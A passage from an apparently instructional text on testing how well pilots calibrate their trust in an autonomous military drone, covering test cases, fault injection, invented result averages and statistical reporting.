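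| Too early, too late or out of order | The drone turns 20 seconds after the pilot's order | Keeps clear and allows for the delay |
| Too long or too short | The drone follows an aircraft out of its assigned area | Calls it back |

The test also needs cases in which the drone looks wrong but is right. For example, it could leave its route to avoid a missile battery the pilot can't see. A pilot who calls it back has under-trusted it. Without such cases, pilots who overrule the drone whenever it surprises them would look perfectly calibrated.

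In the live flights, testers should introduce faults only in the pilot's display, by showing false information or leaving information out, while the drone flies normally and a controller on the ground stands ready to take over. They should test late turns and straying off course in the simulator. They should also tell the pilots beforehand that the drone may make mistakes, but not when, and vary the timing so that pilots don't learn to expect a fault in the last five minutes.

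#### How to report the results

Testers should put trust next to the performance of the machine and the team, separately for each condition. Here are invented averages for the 24 pilots in the simulator:

| | Clear | Radar jamming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust on the short form (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Pilots' estimate of the drone's accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Drone's actual accuracy | 95% | 70% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 50% | 75% |
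| Right labels rejected | 5% | 7% |
| Correct decisions by pilot and drone | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Correct decisions by pilots alone | 85% | 80% |

The pilots overestimate the drone's accuracy under jamming by 18 points, and they do worse with its labels than without them. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for that gap runs from about 13 to 23 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. A tester who reported only the trust scores would miss both problems and might recommend the drone for service, because the scores show that pilots trust it in all conditions.

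The pilots need to know when jamming affects the drone. Lowering their trust in general would be a mistake, because they already reject a few correct labels in clear conditions. The builders could add a warning to the display or withhold labels when jamming is heavy, and instructors could show pilots examples of the drone's mistakes. Testers should then repeat the jamming missions to check that pilots reject more wrong labels without rejecting many more correct ones.

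The tester should also say which questions the test was too small to answer. With 24 pilots who each fly both in clear conditions and under jamming, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in trust of about 0.65 points between the two, on the same assumptions as before. But it has only a 29 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between pilots' trust and their use of the drone. If that correlation isn't significant, the tester shouldn't report that trust has no effect on use.

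Six of the pilots also fly with the real drone, mainly to check the simulator, because six are too few for any correlation. Testers can compare how often these pilots open the drone's images in each setting, and how far their estimates of its accuracy fall when the display shows a false label. If they are much more cautious in the air, pilots probably accept a smaller share of wrong labels on real missions than the 75 percent accepted in the simulator. The Air Force would then need more live flights before deciding how much to restrict the drone under jamming.
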